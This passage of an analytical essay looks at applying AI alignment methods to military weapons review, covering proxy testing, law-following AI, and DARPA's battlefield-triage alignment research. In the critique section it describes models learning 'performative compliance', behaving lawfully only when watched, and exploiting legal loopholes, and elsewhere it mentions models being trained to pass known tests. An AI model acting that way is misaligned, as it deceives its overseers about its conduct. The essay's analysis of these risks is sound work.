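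These numbers are invented, but the extra 200 pictures would cost little compared with a weapon. The hard part is guessing which proxy to test for. Interpretability methods can help by showing which parts of a picture most affect the model's answer. Of all the alignment methods, this one seems to most deserve a place in every legal review, because a lawyer can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes radars from building sites without knowing what it responds to.

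Adversarial testing is less new to the military, since the Pentagon's directive already requires tests against realistic countermeasures. AI companies could contribute their practice of employing people full time to make models fail, helped by software that tries thousands of variations overnight. A reviewer should ask who these testers work for, because someone whose promotion depends on the weapon entering service has little reason to try even a simple countermeasure that might defeat it.

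The review body should rerun a fixed set of tests on every new version and compare the results with those of the version officials approved, so that small monthly changes can't add up unnoticed. Reviewers should also keep some tests hidden from the engineers, who might otherwise train the model to pass them.

Weapons developers could write behaviour specifications like the ones AI companies publish, such as Claude's constitution, but they couldn't safely publish all of the contents. A specification for the radar drones would define what they must do when the link fails, when two sensors disagree or when a civilian vehicle stops beside a radar. Testers could check the drones' behaviour against it, and operators would know what to expect. But an enemy who read that the drones hold fire when they lose contact would jam the link. A reasonable compromise is to give reviewers and a legislative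 committee the full specification and to publish the parts that don't help an enemy, such as who approves changes to it.

### Software that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. It calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and argues that a government that relied on them would be more prone to tyranny, because they may follow unlawful orders more willingly than human officials do. Punishment afterwards is a weak safeguard in government, since immunity often protects officials and the state. Older proposals had engineers translate each legal rule into code, but current language models can read and reason about the law as written. The paper notes that leading AI companies already tell their agents to follow the law.

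Unlike a recognition model, a language model that helps prepare target files can read a treaty. It could refuse to forward a file that has no record of legal advice, relies on outdated pictures or names a place on the no-strike list. It could do this for all of a thousand targets, which a hurried officer could not. It would be less dependable at judging proportionality and, like a human lawyer, it would rely on the file being accurate. Reviewers should therefore want law-following software to apply clear rules and catch missing records, but leave judgments about proportionality to people.

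O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on AI agents. That conflicts with the law of war and the Geneva text, which keep responsibility with people and states. A military could keep the refusal without accepting the legal theory, and the commander would remain responsible whether or not the software objects. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI (2026)* raises the related difficulty that many laws depend on intent, which doesn't transfer easily to AI. Several war crimes also depend on intent.

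The sharpest criticism is that the training may not work. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal structure feasible but sees no technical reason why obedience to law should be easier to instil than good values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may find a loophole, while following its spirit requires the moral judgements that the proposal was meant to avoid. A model might also learn "performative compliance", behaving lawfully only when it expects to be watched. The framework could then become a "liability tool" that rewards the appearance of lawful conduct. In a military headquarters, an officer might approve a doubtful strike more readily because the software had flagged no legal problem.

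Hernandez Delgado suggests borrowing from the rules for Spanish investment funds, which need a regulator's approval before they can operate. An AI agent would need similar approval, and any material retraining could trigger a new review. In August 2025 more than forty scholars met to discuss law-following AI, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they agreed on how to achieve it.

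### Aligning a machine with a medic

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has already borrowed the idea of alignment. Its *In the Moment* programme studies whether people are more willing to delegate a serious decision to an AI that decides as they would. The programme began with battlefield triage, the choice of whom to treat first, because experts often disagree about it.

Researchers first measure a medic's preferences with a series of hypothetical cases. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, a language model then rates how strongly each option expresses a given preference, and the system uses simple arithmetic to select the option closest to the medic's profile. *ALIGN (2025)* describes a case involving a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft. When the system is set to give weight to moral desert, it first treats the person who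 intervened.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 people in military medicine, drawn from a group of mostly combat medics. Participants tended to trust an AI more when its decisions more closely matched their own preferences, but the correlation was about 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an aligned system and an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

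*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Agreement with the AI raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. Explanations helped mostly when the participant already agreed with the AI, so they seem to have strengthened trust more than created it. British researchers held trials in October 2025 and told participants only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design but gives no results.

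These studies measure whether people will delegate, but a weapons reviewer needs to know whether they should. The 85% comes from a forced choice, so it doesn't show how many medics would have preferred to keep the decision. Trust can also increase without good reason. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI (2026)*, a one-point rise in a participant's trust was associated with about fifteen times the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation. An editable diagram of the situation was also associated with more delegation, but it did not reliably make delegation match trust. The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation with no human overseeing the decision and extends the work to cyber defence.

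One of the preferences, how far a medic favours patients from their own unit, also raises a legal problem, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Dstl applies this preference to patients with comparable injuries, where a medic has to choose somehow, so it may do no harm in those cases. But a system that learned the preference from such cases might also apply it when injuries differ, and make an enemy prisoner with a worse wound wait. That would break the law even though the system matched the medic's profile.

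A reviewer could repurpose the programme's measurements to find cases in which the software and its commander would disagree, and examine those cases before deployment. Experiments that measure control itself would also help. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) designed one around pandemic triage and proposed assessing subjective, normative and moral control separately.

### Whether borrowing makes weapons look safer than they are

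Many alignment researchers would hesitate to give these methods to a defence ministry. A minister could tell parliament that a weapon is "aligned" or "law-following" when it has only been shown to pass some tests on radars. Governments that oppose a treaty could cite the same tests as proof that they don't need one. Kitware already describes its triage work as advancing "ethical, trustworthy AI", based on experiments about trust and agreement.

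The objection is strongest against methods whose success means more delegation. It is much weaker against a test for learned proxies, which gives a reviewer grounds to reject a weapon or restrict where it can operate. Refusing to share such a test would not keep the radar drones out of service, and it would leave people near a building site at greater risk. Better tests can still speed up deployment by giving a hesitant commander the confidence to use a weapon. Whether that is bad depends on whether the confidence is justified, which is hard for outsiders to judge because most military testing is secret.

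Testing cannot answer the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Someone who holds that view can consistently help to test a weapon aimed at radars and refuse to help with one aimed at people. Before testing a weapon they are willing to work on, researchers could ask the ministry which test result would keep it out of service and who outside the programme would see that result. If the ministry can't name such a result, it probably wants the researchers for their reputation.
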